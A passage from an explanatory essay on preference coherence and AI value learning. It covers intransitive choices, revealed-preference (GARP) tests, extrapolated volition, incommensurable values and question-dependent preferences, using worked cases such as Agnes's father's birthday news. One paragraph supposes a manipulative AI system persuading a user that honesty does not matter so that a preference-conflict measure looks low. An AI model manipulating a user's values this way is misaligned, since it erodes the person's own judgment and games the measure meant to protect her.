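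One student preferred the higher prize in 75–85% of choices between neighbouring gambles, but picked the $5.00 gamble over the $4.00 one only 15% of the time. For five of the eight students, a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that their majority choices were transitive. Another student said he went by the prize when the gambles were close and by the chance of winning when they were far apart. When asked whether this might make his choices circular, he replied, "I do not think so, but I am not sure."

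Because Tversky selected the students for their tendency towards circles, the experiment shows that circles can happen but not how common they are. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober (2011), in *Transitivity of Preferences*, also doubt that the students' preferences were intransitive at all. They imagine an adviser who lets a student name two meeting places and picks whichever is nearer to where she has taught that day. From nearest to farthest, the places are:

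- on Mondays, the alumni centre, the library, the coffee shop;
- on Wednesdays, the library, the coffee shop, the alumni centre;
- on Fridays, the coffee shop, the alumni centre, the library.

Over many weeks, she picks the alumni centre over the library, the library over the coffee shop, and the coffee shop over the alumni centre, each two-thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle, although her preferences on any given day are transitive. The day of the week is hidden context, like the topics missing from Viktor's record.

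Changes in a person's ranking can explain only some circular choices. A circle of three options involves three choices (A over B, B over C and C over A), and any one ranking can agree with at most two of them. If a person always chooses by some ranking, however often it changes, the rates at which they make these three choices can add up to at most 2. The adviser's rates add up to exactly 2, which is within this limit. The car buyer makes each choice in his circle seven times in ten, so his rates add up to 2.1, and changing rankings can't fully explain his choices.

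Tversky's first student chose the $5.00 gamble over the $4.50 one 70% of the time, the $4.50 gamble over the $4.00 one 60% of the time, and the $4.00 gamble over the $5.00 one 85% of the time. These rates add up to 2.15, which is 0.15 over the limit of 2. But each rate is based on only twenty choices, and that excess on its own is within ordinary sampling error. Regenwetter and colleagues reconsidered Tversky's results along with those of more than twenty other studies of humans and animals. In the data they tested, significant violations of the limit were about as rare as expected by chance. They conclude that most choices that look circular are consistent with transitive preferences that vary over time. In their model, every choice reflects what the person prefers at that moment, so they don't attribute the variation to random error.

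In *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, Birnbaum (2011) disputes their method, which assumes that people draw a ranking at random for each choice. People can also stay within the limit without having transitive preferences. Someone whose preferences run in one circle on half of all days and in the opposite circle on the rest would choose each option in a pair half the time, for a total of 1.5. But Birnbaum (2010) found that few people's choices fit the kind of rule Tversky described, so stable circles seem uncommon, at least for gambles. Boerstler and colleagues did not look for them in the kidney choices, and their formula assumes that there are none.

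### Choices at different prices

A value function must settle trade-offs at every rate of exchange, so a more demanding test varies the rate. Economists check the resulting choices against the generalised axiom of revealed preference (GARP). Suppose a person with a fixed budget chooses among bundles of two goods. Her choice reveals that she finds the chosen bundle at least as good as any other she could have afforded, and better than any that was cheaper. She violates GARP if her choices reveal, directly or through a chain of comparisons, that she finds one bundle both at least as good as another and worse than it.

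Say Irene gives away $10,000 a year, divided between eye operations and school places. In the first year, an operation costs $1,000 and a school place $2,000, and in the second year the prices are swapped.

| | Irene's choice | Its cost | The bundle she chose in the other year | Its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First year | 2 operations, 4 places | $10,000 | 4 operations, 2 places | $8,000 |
| Second year | 4 operations, 2 places | $10,000 | 2 operations, 4 places | $8,000 |

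In the first year, she could have had four operations and two places with $2,000 left over, enough for a third place. She passed that up, so she must find two operations and four places better than four operations and two places. In the second year she reveals the opposite, because she could have had two operations and four places with enough left over for a third operation. No single function fits both choices. (The test assumes that more of either good is better, which excludes a function that gives every bundle zero.)

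Now suppose Irene pays for four operations and three places in the first year, and three operations and four places in the second. Each bundle costs $10,000 in the year she chooses it but would cost $11,000 in the other year. Her choices don't conflict, because she could not afford either bundle in the year she chose the other. One function that fits her choices is the smaller of x + 2y and 2x + y, where x is the number of operations and y is the number of places. In the first year, x + 2y is the cost of a bundle in thousands of dollars, so no bundle she can afford scores above 10, and the one she chose scores exactly 10. The same is true in the second year, when the cost is 2x + y.

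Sydney Afriat proved in the 1960s that this holds generally. If a person's choices from such budgets satisfy GARP, some function that gives higher numbers to larger bundles fits them all. GARP also rules out circles, because a chain can link three or more bundles. But it is more lenient than a repeat test. If Irene faces the same prices twice and spends her whole budget on a different bundle each time, GARP allows it, because she may find the two bundles equally good.

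### Trading civilians against soldiers

Guzmán, Barbato and colleagues (2022), in *A moral trade-off system produces intuitive judgments that are rational and coherent*, applied this test to a moral dilemma. They asked 1,745 American adults how a country that is certain to win a war should end it. The country can fight only with conventional weapons, in which case many of its soldiers will die, or bomb civilians to make the enemy surrender sooner. In one version, six million soldiers will die if there is no bombing, and almost none will die if four million civilians are killed. Options between these extremes save about six soldiers for every four civilians killed.

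Unlike the trolley cases, the dilemma allows compromises, and 71% of participants made at least one. Across 21 scenarios, Guzmán and colleagues varied how many soldiers would die for each civilian spared, from about 1.2 to 7. Each participant judged all 21 twice. In one round, the civilians had opposed the war and the soldiers were conscripts. In the other, either the civilians had supported the war or the soldiers had volunteered.

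The table shows how often people violated GARP in the round where neither group was willing, along with three kinds of simulated participant:

| | No violations | Seven or fewer violations | Median number of violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| All participants | 71% | 94% | 0 |
| Participants who compromised | 59% | 92% | 0 |
| Simulated: random answers | about 0% | 1% | 61 |
| Simulated: each answer drawn from a different real participant | about 0% | 5% | 45 |
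| Simulated: consistent except for one random answer | 39% | 76% | 1 |

In the other rounds, 77% and 78% of participants had no violations. The most anyone could have had was 152.

The overall pass rate slightly overstates how consistent people are, because 367 people always chose the same extreme in both rounds, such as never killing a civilian, and that pattern cannot violate GARP. The test was harder for people who compromised, but most of them still passed. Simulated participants assembled from many people's answers almost never passed, so the consistency lies within each person's answers.

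Guzmán and colleagues conclude that the mind has a system that weighs moral values and finds the option that is most right, but the test can't establish that much. Someone who always saved half of the civilians and half of the soldiers would also pass if exact halves were always available. The number of civilians spared multiplied by the number of soldiers saved is highest at the halfway point, so a value function fits this person's choices even if they never weighed anything. As a group, the participants did more than choose the halfway point, because they saved a larger share of the soldiers when each civilian death saved more of them.

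In the psychologist Joshua Greene's rival theory, emotion leads people to treat harming bystanders as forbidden, while reasoning leads them to add up lives. Greene replied that this theory allows for compromises. In *Reply to Greene*, Cosmides, Barbato and colleagues (2023) answer that it still can't explain compromises that satisfy GARP. Whichever theory is right, a value function describes these choices.

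Between the two rounds, 78% of participants changed some of their answers, which matters more to a designer. Guzmán and colleagues think that people construct a value function for each situation and then discard it. But a single function could also produce these changes if it counted the deaths of willing and unwilling people differently. The changes were mostly orderly, in that 69% of participants never sacrificed more members of a group when it was unwilling than when it was willing, compared with under 1% of simulated participants.

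### Why the kidney choices look less consistent

The war and kidney studies' results conflict less than they seem to. Guzmán's participants answered everything in about fifteen minutes, while the kidney studies gave people days to change their minds. Boerstler and colleagues also chose half of their repeated pairs to divide opinion, and those pairs produced most of the instability. GARP treats some changes of mind as indifference, while a repeat test counts them all as inconsistency. Guzmán and colleagues never repeated a scenario under the same conditions, so some of the people who passed GARP might have failed a repeat test a week later.

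People's moral judgments also vary with their relationship to the person being judged. In *Do Social Relationships Influence Moral Judgment?*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2025) had 273 American and 301 Chinese participants rate 24 acts, such as eating more than a fair share of food bought together. The person responsible was a parent, a superior, a colleague or a salesperson. On average, participants judged parents most leniently and salespeople most harshly. The relationship made more difference to the Chinese participants' judgments, which were stricter than the Americans' for everyone except parents.

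Ding and colleagues report only averages, not how often individuals changed their verdicts, so they give no figure comparable to the 14% for kidneys. They say the design compared separate groups, but they also say that participants rated every act in all four relationships, and their statistics fit the second description. In an earlier experiment with Chinese students, ratings for different relationships correlated at 0.52 to 0.72, so students who were harsh about one relationship tended to be harsh about the others. The average ratings were close, at 5.37 for parents and 5.61 for superiors on a seven-point scale.

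These choices are all consistent in the sense that matters for a value function, because the designer can include the relationship in the description of the outcome, as with the country in Nora's case.

### What a designer can infer

Passing a test within one task does not show that a person has one function across tasks. Suppose Irene satisfies GARP in both the charity and kidney tasks. The designer then has two functions, each with its own arbitrary unit, and still doesn't know how many school places she would give up to shorten a patient's wait by a year. These tests also don't cover all the coherence conditions. GARP, as used here, concerns outcomes that are certain, so someone who passes may still choose among gambles as people do in Allais's case. The kidney and war studies required an answer, so they could not show whether a person found two options impossible to compare.

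A person who fails a repeat test may still have a value function. She may have been indifferent between the options or changed her mind. Flanigan and Si (2026) suggest in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* that the format of the question may also have hidden a conflict between her priorities.

| Result | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Boerstler and colleagues: people departed from their usual choice 10–14% of the time on divisive kidney pairs, and 1% or less on easy ones | A single answer is a poor guide to close decisions | Whether the person was indifferent, undecided or changing her mind |
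| Keswani and colleagues: 6–20% on similar pairs, with some people's weights shifting | A model of one person can become outdated within days | Which of her answers the AI should follow |
| Tversky: five of eight selected students made significantly circular choices | Simple rules can lead to circles | How common circles are, especially in moral choices |
| Regenwetter and colleagues: most apparent circles fit changing transitive preferences | Circular majorities are weak evidence against a ranking at any one time | Whether one ranking lasts |
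| Guzmán and colleagues: 71–78% never violated GARP, compared with about 0–1% of random responders | One function can describe most people's trade-offs within a task | Whether it holds for other tasks, at other times or under risk |
| Ding and colleagues: average ratings of the same acts varied with the relationship | Outcomes should include who did what to whom | How often an individual's verdict changes |

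## Deciding whether a conflict is a mistake or part of what the person values

Agnes has an AI system that answers her elderly father's emails while she is at work. In January, its designer asked her whether the system should tell him about bad test results if they arrived on his birthday. She said yes, because he has a right to the truth. In March, bad results arrived on his birthday. He asked about them, and the system told him. Agnes said it should have waited a day.

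When a person's answers conflict, repeating the question would not show why. One answer may be a mistake she would take back if she thought about it. She may care about both honesty and kindness and have no scale for weighing them against each other. Or she may have had no preference until somebody asked. The designer should help her correct a mistake, but should record both answers if each expresses something she values.

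### Mistakes that reflection would remove

People often take back one of their conflicting judgments. In the interviews about kidney allocation, two participants reversed their view of dependents when they had to give reasons. Ideal-adviser theories generalise from such cases and hold that what is good for a person is what a better-informed and clearer-thinking version of her would want for her. On this view, if that version of Agnes would settle on one answer, the other was a mistake.

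The best-known proposal of this kind for AI is Yudkowsky's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004), which proposed that an AI should do what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster, and were more like the people they wished to be. The LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* explains the idea with two boxes. Fred wants a diamond and picks box A, but you know that the diamond is in box B. Although Fred's decision is for box A, his volition is for box B because he wants the diamond, so if you want to help him, you should give him box B.

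Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* reserves the proposal for an extremely advanced AI whose builders are extremely confident that they can align it with complicated targets. Agnes's designer could at most approximate it. The word "coherent" also refers to agreement between people, since the AI would act only to the extent that most people's extrapolated wishes agree. For one person, the corresponding question is whether different ways of extrapolating her wishes would give the same answer.

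Fred's case is easy because he has one goal and one false belief. But learning more can also change a person's goals. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* contrasts a hunter-gatherer who wants to become chief with a computer scientist who wants to solve a puzzle about patterns on a grid. If the hunter-gatherer learned everything the scientist knows, he might stop wanting to be chief instead of finding a better way to become one. It is hard to say whether that would correct his original wish or replace it.

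The order in which a person learns things may matter too. David Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that an ideal adviser would have to know from the inside what many different lives are like, but that living one life changes how the next one feels. Joe Carlsmith (2021), in *On the Limits of Idealized Values*, argued that a person can be idealised in many ways, which may give different results. The person then has to decide which to trust, and her idealised self cannot decide for her.

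A toy model shows how this could happen to Agnes. Suppose her leaning towards honesty is a number from 0 to 1, starting at 0.5, and she tells her father at once if it is above 0.5. A memoir by a man whose family hid his illness from him moves the number halfway towards 1. A friend's account of a father who spent his last birthday in terror moves it halfway towards 0. If she reads the memoir first, the number rises to 0.75 and then falls to 0.375, so she waits. If she hears her friend's account first, it falls to 0.25 and then rises to 0.625, so she tells her father.

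If Agnes keeps alternating between the same two stories, her leaning settles at about two-thirds after each reading of the memoir and one-third after each talk with her friend, so her answer always depends on which came last. A more level-headed Agnes might weigh both stories together, but then the designer's choice of how she should reflect affects the result.

Reflection may still help, since many conflicts probably come out the same way in any order, especially those that depend on a plain error of fact, as Fred's does. A designer could simulate several courses of reflection and correct Agnes's answer only when they all agree. This would be a sensible precaution, but it gives no guidance when the simulations disagree, as they may about her father's birthday.

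### Building one function out of partial preferences

Stuart Armstrong helped prove that behaviour alone is not enough to tell a person's values from their mistakes. In his 2019 research agenda, *Synthesising a human's preferences into a utility function*, he proposed a method that starts instead from partial preferences, the limited comparisons people make in their heads when they imagine two situations that differ in some respect and ignore almost everything else. Agnes has one partial preference for telling her father the truth and another for letting him enjoy his birthday.

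The designer would find these preferences by asking the person short hypothetical questions, which are less likely to change her views than long reflection. The designer would then work out what the person's preferences refer to in the real world and give each a weight. The designer could adjust these weights using the person's preferences about her own preferences, which Armstrong calls meta-preferences. Finally, the designer would combine everything into one utility function, using default rules for any remaining conflicts.

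Suppose Agnes's preference for telling him at once has a weight of 6, and her preference for an untroubled birthday has a weight of 7. On these numbers, the system should wait. But she suspects that she mostly wants to avoid an awkward phone call, and she would like that motive to count for less. If the designer halves the second weight to 3.5 to reflect her view of her own motives, the system should follow her January answer and tell him.

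The method always produces a function that an AI system can use, and nobody has to guess what a perfectly wise Agnes would think. But it would also produce one for a person who had no single value function to begin with, so producing one for Agnes is no evidence that she had one. The numbers 6 and 7 can be compared only on a common scale, and if her own mind doesn't contain one, the designer has to supply it. Armstrong aims for a synthesis that is good enough and does not claim that only one is correct. An objector can accept the result as a practical solution and still deny that Agnes's original conflict was a mistake.

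### Values with no common scale

Isaiah Berlin thought that goods such as liberty and equality conflict at the most basic level. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he accepted that people sometimes cannot make a reasoned choice between them. Queloz (2025), in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, stresses that this claim applies to a single person's values as well as to disputes between groups. His examples include truthfulness and kindness, loyalty and honesty, and justice and mercy. On this view, Agnes may have been right in both January and March about what mattered.

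Paul also has two values, but one function fits his choices because he trades years of life for literacy at a fixed rate. The case against a function needs options that a person cannot rank and does not regard as equal. The usual argument for such options is the small-improvement argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* presents it with an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which somebody could have a successful career as a lawyer or as a clarinettist:

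1. Neither career is better than the other.
2. The legal career with a slightly higher salary is better than the original legal career.
3. The improved legal career is still not better than the musical one.
4. If the two original careers were equally good, anything better than one of them would be better than the other. The improved legal career would then be better than the musical one, which contradicts step 3.
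5. So neither of the original careers is better, and they are not equally good either.

No value function can reproduce these judgments. If neither career scores higher, both must have the same score. The raise must then lift the score for law above the score for music, but the person denies that the improved legal career is better than the musical one. Philosophers call such options incommensurable, a word they also use for values that lack a common scale. R. Duncan Luce published an earlier version of Raz's argument, about preferences, in 1958 and credited it to Howard Raiffa.

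The designer can test this by slightly improving one of Agnes's options. Suppose her father's doctor could call him on his birthday, straight after he gets the news. If Agnes had been indifferent between telling him and waiting, the call should make her prefer telling him. If she agrees that the call would help but still can't say which option is better, she wasn't indifferent.

Raz also argued that refusing to compare can be part of what a person values. Many people would be indignant if somebody offered them a large sum to leave their spouse for a month. On Raz's account, they think treating companionship and money as exchangeable is incompatible with being a proper companion, not that companionship is worth more than the money. Ruth Chang objects that incommensurability then depends on which social conventions a person takes part in. Even if Chang is right, a designer who asks Agnes how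 much money would make up for deceiving her father should not treat her refusal to answer as missing data.

Critics who believe in one basic value explain such conflicts differently. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes how the contribution of any one good may shrink as a person gets more of it. Perhaps Agnes cares only about her father's well-being. Knowing the truth usually contributes a great deal to it, but hearing it one day earlier contributes very little. This may well explain why she would rather wait until after his birthday. It doesn't explain why she said the opposite in January, or why a small improvement to one option wouldn't settle the matter if she knows how much each option contributes.

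### Whether she is merely uncertain

She may not know how much each option contributes to what she values. Critics of the small-improvement argument say that one career is better, or that the two are exactly equal, but the person can't tell which. If so, she may have a single value function without knowing what it is. That would explain why a small raise in one career doesn't make her prefer it, just as someone who can't tell which of two distant mountains is higher still won't be certain after learning that one has grown by an inch.

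Chang (2002), in *The Possibility of Parity*, replies with a case that ignorance does not easily explain. You taste a cup of coffee and a cup of jasmine tea, and neither tastes better to you. A slightly more fragrant tea would taste better than the first tea, but not better than the coffee. You know what both drinks taste like, and nobody is in a better position to say which one you like more. A critic who blames ignorance would have to say that one of them does taste better to you, or that they taste exactly equally good, and that you cannot find out which.

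Careers and moral questions are different, since a person can be wrong about them. For these, Chang imagines a committee that must decide which of two philosophers, Aye and Bea, has shown more talent in her writings. The members study the work thoroughly, consult experts, and conclude that neither has shown more talent. They have a lot of evidence, and it seems to support their conclusion. Critics who believe there is always a hidden ranking must explain why careful people so often miss it.

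The reply works better for some of Agnes's judgments than for others. If she is only reporting which outcome she would prefer, she is much like the person comparing drinks. But if she thinks there is a right answer about what she owes her father, she could still not know it, however carefully she examines her feelings.

Chang also gives a version of the argument that doesn't depend on any particular comparison. It starts with a legal career that would become better than a philosophical one if its salary rose enough, and worse if its salary fell enough. It assumes that a single dollar can't turn a worse career into a better one when the careers are so different. Then there must be some salary at which the legal career is neither better nor worse. The two careers can't be equal at that salary, because then fifty cents more would make the legal career better and fifty cents less would make it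 worse, so a difference of one dollar would turn a worse career into a better one.

This looks like the ancient puzzle about baldness. Losing one hair never seems to make someone bald, but someone who keeps losing hairs will end up bald. John Broome and others think that the hard comparisons are vague in the same way. On their view, it is neither true nor false that the legal career is better, just as it may be neither true nor false that a man with thinning hair is bald. If so, the small-improvement argument may fail to show that all three standard relations are false. Broome also argues that vagueness leaves no room for incommensurability, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports many counterexamples to the principle behind that argument.

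The designer doesn't need to settle the whole dispute. If Agnes is uncertain, more information may help. For example, she might stop hesitating if she learned that her father had told a nurse he always wants to hear bad news at once. If the comparison is vague or the options are incommensurable, no further fact about her father will reveal a number that settles the comparison.

### Chang's fourth relation

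Chang thinks that many incommensurable options can be compared. Her example is whether Mozart or Michelangelo was more creative. Suppose that neither was, and that they weren't equally creative. Imagine a series of sculptors that starts with Michelangelo and ends with a hopeless one called Talentlessi, each slightly worse than the one before in a single respect. Mozart was clearly more creative than Talentlessi, so the two are comparable. Chang assumes that one such small change can't make comparable things incomparable. Applying this to each step back up the series, she concludes that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable too.

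Since they are comparable but neither better, worse nor equal, they must stand in a fourth relation, which Chang calls being "on a par". The weak point is the assumption about small changes, which comes close to assuming the conclusion, because someone who believes that some things can't be compared will say that comparability ends somewhere along the series.

If Chang is right, a person who can't rank two options may still have compared them successfully. Chang thinks a choice is justified only if the options can be compared, so a choice between these two could still be justified. But a value function can't represent parity, because it can only give one option a higher number than the other, a lower number or the same number. Chang therefore doubts that standard utility functions can adequately model rational preferences.

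A designer might give each option a range of values instead of a single number, and count one option as better only if its whole range lies above the other's. Say a legal career gets 60 to 80 and a musical career gets 65 to 75. The ranges overlap, so neither career is better, and a small raise that moves law to 61 to 81 doesn't change that. But law's new range also overlaps its old one, so by the same rule the raise has not improved the legal career. Other rules avoid this problem, but Chang argues in *Parity, interval value, and choice* that parity is incompatible with any representation of value by intervals.

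### Filling the gaps in a person's values

Incommensurability also affects what an AI can infer about cases it has never seen. Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, has suggested that language models can overcome errors in their training data because true things are connected in a "web of truth", while lies don't fit in. Queloz compares such a model to a detective whose witnesses have conspired to lie. Their stories may agree with one another, but they will eventually contradict something the detective knows. Connections between truths also help to fill gaps. For example, anyone who knows that Paris is west of Prague can work out that Prague is east of Paris.

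Queloz doubts that truths about values are connected so tightly. When two beliefs about geography conflict, at least one is false, but when honesty supports telling Agnes's father and kindness supports waiting, both considerations may be genuine. She can act on one without giving up the other, and may then feel regret or have a reason to apologise. A model also can't infer from her putting honesty first about test results whether she would put it first when writing her father's eulogy. If Queloz is right, a model cannot rely on consistency to correct and complete its picture of her values as it can with a map.

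The psychologist Joshua Greene, as quoted by Queloz, writes that before we put our values into machines, we must work out "how to make our values clear and consistent". Greene favours utilitarianism partly because it offers a unified way to weigh values. Queloz objects that removing inconsistencies in this way may remove part of what the model was supposed to learn.

Queloz's argument leaves open the possibility that a model can learn about Agnes's values. "Honesty is a reason to tell him" and "kindness is a reason to wait" can both be true, just as a car can be both fast and expensive, so a model can represent both. A person's judgments also need not be erratic, even if no system of moral truths lies behind them. In the study about soldiers and civilians, one value function could describe most participants' answers within the task. A model with enough of Agnes's past choices might predict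 her next one quite well.

Queloz accepts that a model could learn which considerations a person finds relevant, but he argues that only she can judge what is most important to her in a particular situation. Even if she decided always to follow the AI's advice, she would still have to decide when and how to act on it. This argument is persuasive when the AI advises her and she makes the decision. It helps less when Agnes is at work, her father has just asked a question, and the system has to answer him or stay silent.

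### Preferences that the question creates

Looking for a mistake or for two competing values assumes that Agnes valued something before the designer asked. Experiments by the psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic in the early 1970s make this doubtful. They offered people pairs of gambles, one with a good chance of a modest prize and one with a small chance of a large prize. Many people chose the gamble with the better odds but set a higher selling price on the other. People apparently pay more attention to the odds when they choose, and to the size of the prize when they name a price. Their choices and prices imply opposite rankings, so at least one of the two does not simply reflect a ranking they already had.

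*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) collects a great deal of evidence that people's stated preferences depend on whether they choose, rate or price the options, and on the wording and order of the questions. It also describes how choosing can change what a person wants. People often like the option they picked more than before and the rejected one less, most often when their original preferences were weak or uncertain. The designer's question to Agnes about the birthday in January may have produced the preference that the system acted on in March.

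If that is what happened, neither of her answers was a mistake about her values, because she had no preference before she was asked. Searching for a more accurate way of asking would also be pointless, since each method would produce its own preference.

But participants almost never changed their answers on the easy kidney pairs, which suggests that people have some preferences before they are asked. A method can distort an answer that reflects an existing preference, just as a bathroom scale can show a different weight on carpet than on tiles. The evidence is most worrying for unfamiliar and closely balanced questions, which are also the ones on which a designer would most like Agnes's guidance.

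Kanwal and Tran propose that designers should stop treating preferences as a fixed target and should limit how AI systems change them. They divide a person's preferences into four layers: short-term wants, practical goals, long-term commitments about who she is, and abstract values. These layers can conflict, as when someone works longer hours to support her family and then has no time for them. They say a system should avoid making such conflicts worse and may help her resolve them, for instance by helping her think the matter over or commit to a plan.

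In their formula, D measures how strongly the layers disagree at each step, and the total must stay below a limit ε:

D₀ + γD₁ + γ²D₂ + … ≤ ε

The factor γ lies between 0 and 1, and a smaller γ gives later conflict less weight. Kanwal and Tran leave open how to measure D, but one of their suggestions amounts to counting the pairs of options that two layers rank in opposite ways. Suppose Agnes's values rank telling her father at once first, telling him the next day second, and saying nothing last. Her short-term wants rank the three options in reverse order, so the layers disagree on all three pairs and D is 3. After a talk about what he would want, she most wants to tell him the next day, then to tell him at once, then to say nothing. The layers now disagree on only one pair, so D falls to 1.

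A manipulative system could do even better by persuading Agnes that honesty doesn't matter, which would reduce D to zero. Kanwal and Tran therefore add other limits. One restricts how far and how fast a system may shift a person's preferences from how they would have developed under some baseline. Another requires that she not reject the result when she looks back on it. These limits help, but somebody has to choose the baseline, and by the time Agnes looks back, the system may have shaped the preferences she uses to judge the result. Kanwal and Tran describe the formulas as a sketch and accept that other limits could also be reasonable.

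Followers of Berlin would have a deeper objection to the formula's penalty for inner conflict, because a daughter who is torn over what to tell her father may understand her situation perfectly well. A generous limit would let her stay torn, but the formula doesn't include a way to decide when she should.

### Looking for signs in one person's answers

To distinguish between these explanations, a designer can show Agnes both of her answers, with the reasons she gave for each, and repeat this on other days in a different order. If she rejects the same answer every time, it was probably a mistake. If she stands by both reasons, and still can't choose when either option is slightly improved and she knows what her father wants, she may have no common scale for honesty and kindness. If her answer changes whenever the designer asks her to rate the options instead of choosing between them, the question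 format is probably causing the conflict.

These signs can mislead, because a preference that Agnes first formed while answering a question in January may have become quite stable by June. The explanation may also differ by topic, so the designer should not apply one classification to everything Agnes says.

### What views about moral truth add

So far, it has not mattered whether Agnes thinks there is a right answer about the birthday. Many people seem to think some moral questions have a right answer and others don't, though it is hard to tell how well their survey answers reflect their beliefs. Even if people do hold this mix of views, philosophers disagree about what follows from it.

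In *Indeterminacy and Variability in Meta-Ethics*, Michael Gill (2009) argued that ordinary moral language is less uniform and determinate than much twentieth-century meta-ethics assumed. Philosophers had asked, for example, whether moral statements express beliefs or attitudes, and had expected one definite answer to cover all ordinary moral talk. But people may talk about theft as if there were objective facts about it, talk about abortion in another way, and have no settled commitment on other matters.

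In *Moral Incoherentism*, Don Loeb (2008) drew a more radical conclusion from such variety. If ordinary moral words commit speakers both to objective moral facts and to the absence of such facts, the words may not refer to anything, just as "round square" doesn't. Gill has replied that variety need not amount to incoherence. That seems right about someone like Marta, who says that only one side can be right about theft but both can be right about abortion. She would contradict herself only if she took both views of the same question, or if she also believed that all moral questions must be alike in this respect.

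Loeb's worry is about what moral words mean, but a value function requires only a consistent ranking. Even if Marta's word "wrong" had no coherent meaning, she could still consistently prefer a world with fewer thefts.

In *The meta-ethical significance of experiments about folk moral objectivism*, Hopster (2019) recommends using the survey data with great caution. Surveys mostly record people's first reactions, while philosophers usually want to know what people would think after reflection. The experimenters' categories also don't always match the philosophers'. Still, Hopster thinks first reactions are at least tentative evidence of considered views.

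Hopster thinks the data mainly weaken arguments that start from how ordinary people talk. The philosopher David Enoch argues that ordinary moral talk seems to presuppose objective moral facts, so realism, the view that such facts exist, should be the default view. One of his reasons is that when people disagree morally, we think only one of them can be right. Hopster replies that this depends heavily on the example. Many people would say this about torture but not about abortion, so a philosopher who considers only clear cases will overestimate how objectivist people are.

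A realist can respond that people's opinions about moral truth don't settle whether it exists. Hopster accepts this and compares belief in moral truth to belief in witches, which was once common but didn't make witches real. Moral facts could also exist even if everybody were a relativist, so no survey can tell a designer whether a moral question has a ground truth. If the question of abortion has one, Marta is wrong to think it doesn't, but a designer who wants to know what she values still has to learn what she prefers.

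### Why a mixed view is compatible with one value function

The coherence conditions concern only a person's rankings, so Nora could have one value function despite her mixed view. A person's beliefs about moral truth can even change completely without changing the function. Suppose Marta's value function subtracts 3 for every theft and 1 for every broken promise. She thinks that theft is wrong whatever anybody believes, and that promises bind only because her society says so. If she then reads some philosophy and reverses both opinions, but still finds a theft exactly three times as bad as a broken promise, the same function still describes her preferences.

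A change of belief can also change her preferences. If a heated conversation led her to rank promises above theft and a friendly one led her to do the reverse, her rankings would conflict whether or not her beliefs about moral truth had changed.

Hopster describes a hypothesis by Jennifer Wright and colleagues that beliefs about moral truth serve to regulate how much disagreement people tolerate. On this account, people treat an issue as closed to personal choice and negotiation if they see it as objective; otherwise, they can still consider it a moral issue while leaving room for others to decide differently. In one of the group's studies, participants said they were less willing to interact with and help people who disagreed with them on moral issues, especially issues they considered objective.

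An AI system could probably infer from a person's stance how far she wants her verdicts to bind other people, though these studies did not test this. Suppose Marta thinks eating meat is wrong, and her system orders lunch for her and six colleagues. The system needs only her verdict to decide what to order for her. If she thinks each person's own standards settle the question, she probably wants it to order whatever her colleagues ask for. If she thinks eating meat is wrong for everyone, she may want it to suggest a vegetarian restaurant or refuse to order meat with her money.

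The inference is uncertain because a person's stance doesn't determine how tolerant she is. An objectivist may think her colleagues are mistaken but that what they eat is none of her business, and a relativist may want to enforce her own community's standards on everyone who lives there. Wright's results are averages across many people, so Marta could be an exception.

Instead of relying on the inference, the designer can ask Marta directly about her colleagues' lunches. The designer could ask whether she would pay ten dollars more for a meal without meat for herself, and whether she would pay the same for a colleague who doesn't share her view. Her answers are preferences about outcomes and belong in her value function, if she has one. The system can learn from them how much weight she gives to other people's conduct, but they don't show that she is entitled to control it. Her colleagues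 have their own views about their lunches, and no amount of information about Marta can resolve a disagreement between her and them.

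## Recording several values from one person and choosing between them

If Agnes stands by both honesty and kindness, the system's designer needs a record that can include both values and a rule for what the system should do when they conflict. The designer could know from the record that she cares about both and still not know what the system should tell her father on his birthday.

### Priorities about whole rules

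A system that acts for someone follows a rule that covers every case it may face, and people care about some properties of the rule as a whole. Flanigan and Si model a person as having several priorities, each with a weight and a complete ranking of all the possible rules. Their main example is a system that decides which of two groups a runaway trolley should spare. A person might want it to save as many people as possible, to save members of her family, and to avoid harming protected groups disproportionately.

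Designers usually show a person one case at a time and ask which group to spare. This works for the first two priorities, because she can count the people and see whether her mother is among them. But whether sparing one group would be disproportionate depends on whom the system sacrifices in all the other cases, which the question doesn't include.

Suppose a rule decides whether each of two identical scholarships goes to Ann or Ben, and Olga wants them to get one each. When Olga is asked who should get the first scholarship, she has a reason to pick Ann if Ben will get the second, and an equally strong reason to pick Ben if Ann will. The two reasons cancel, so her answer doesn't show that she wants equality.

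Now suppose Ann is Olga's niece, and Olga gives equality 90% of the weight and family 10%. Equality favors neither candidate in a single comparison, so family decides her answers and she picks Ann both times. A program that learns from these answers will put all the weight on family and award both scholarships to Ann. By Olga's weights, that outcome scores 0.10, while one scholarship each would score 0.95 (0.90 for equality and 0.05 because half the scholarships go to family). Flanigan and Si prove that when a priority cancels out like this, no number of single-case comparisons can reveal its weight.

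Other priorities of this kind also produce misleading evidence. Say Olga's only aim is for Ann to get 55% of the scholarships and Ben 45%. With two scholarships to award, the closest she can get is one each. If Flanigan and Si's formula measures the squared distance from her targets, switching one scholarship to Ann reduces it by 0.6 when Ben would otherwise have both, while switching one to Ben reduces it by only 0.4 when Ann would otherwise have both. On balance Olga leans towards Ann in each case, so the program again gives Ann both scholarships.

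These results assume that Olga treats every way of handling the other scholarship alike when she answers. But a real person might guess what will happen to it, or a designer could tell her by including the rest of the rule in the question. The proofs therefore show a problem only with questions that leave the rest of the rule out.

### Conflict and indifference

A person may also be unable to choose between two options in a single case, either because she is indifferent or because she is in conflict. Flanigan and Si distinguish the two by adding up the weighted reasons that her priorities give for each option, which yields totals s₁ and s₂. She is indifferent if s₁ + s₂ is below some threshold, because little she cares about is at stake. She is in conflict if the sum is above the threshold but the difference between s₁ and s₂ is a small fraction of the sum.

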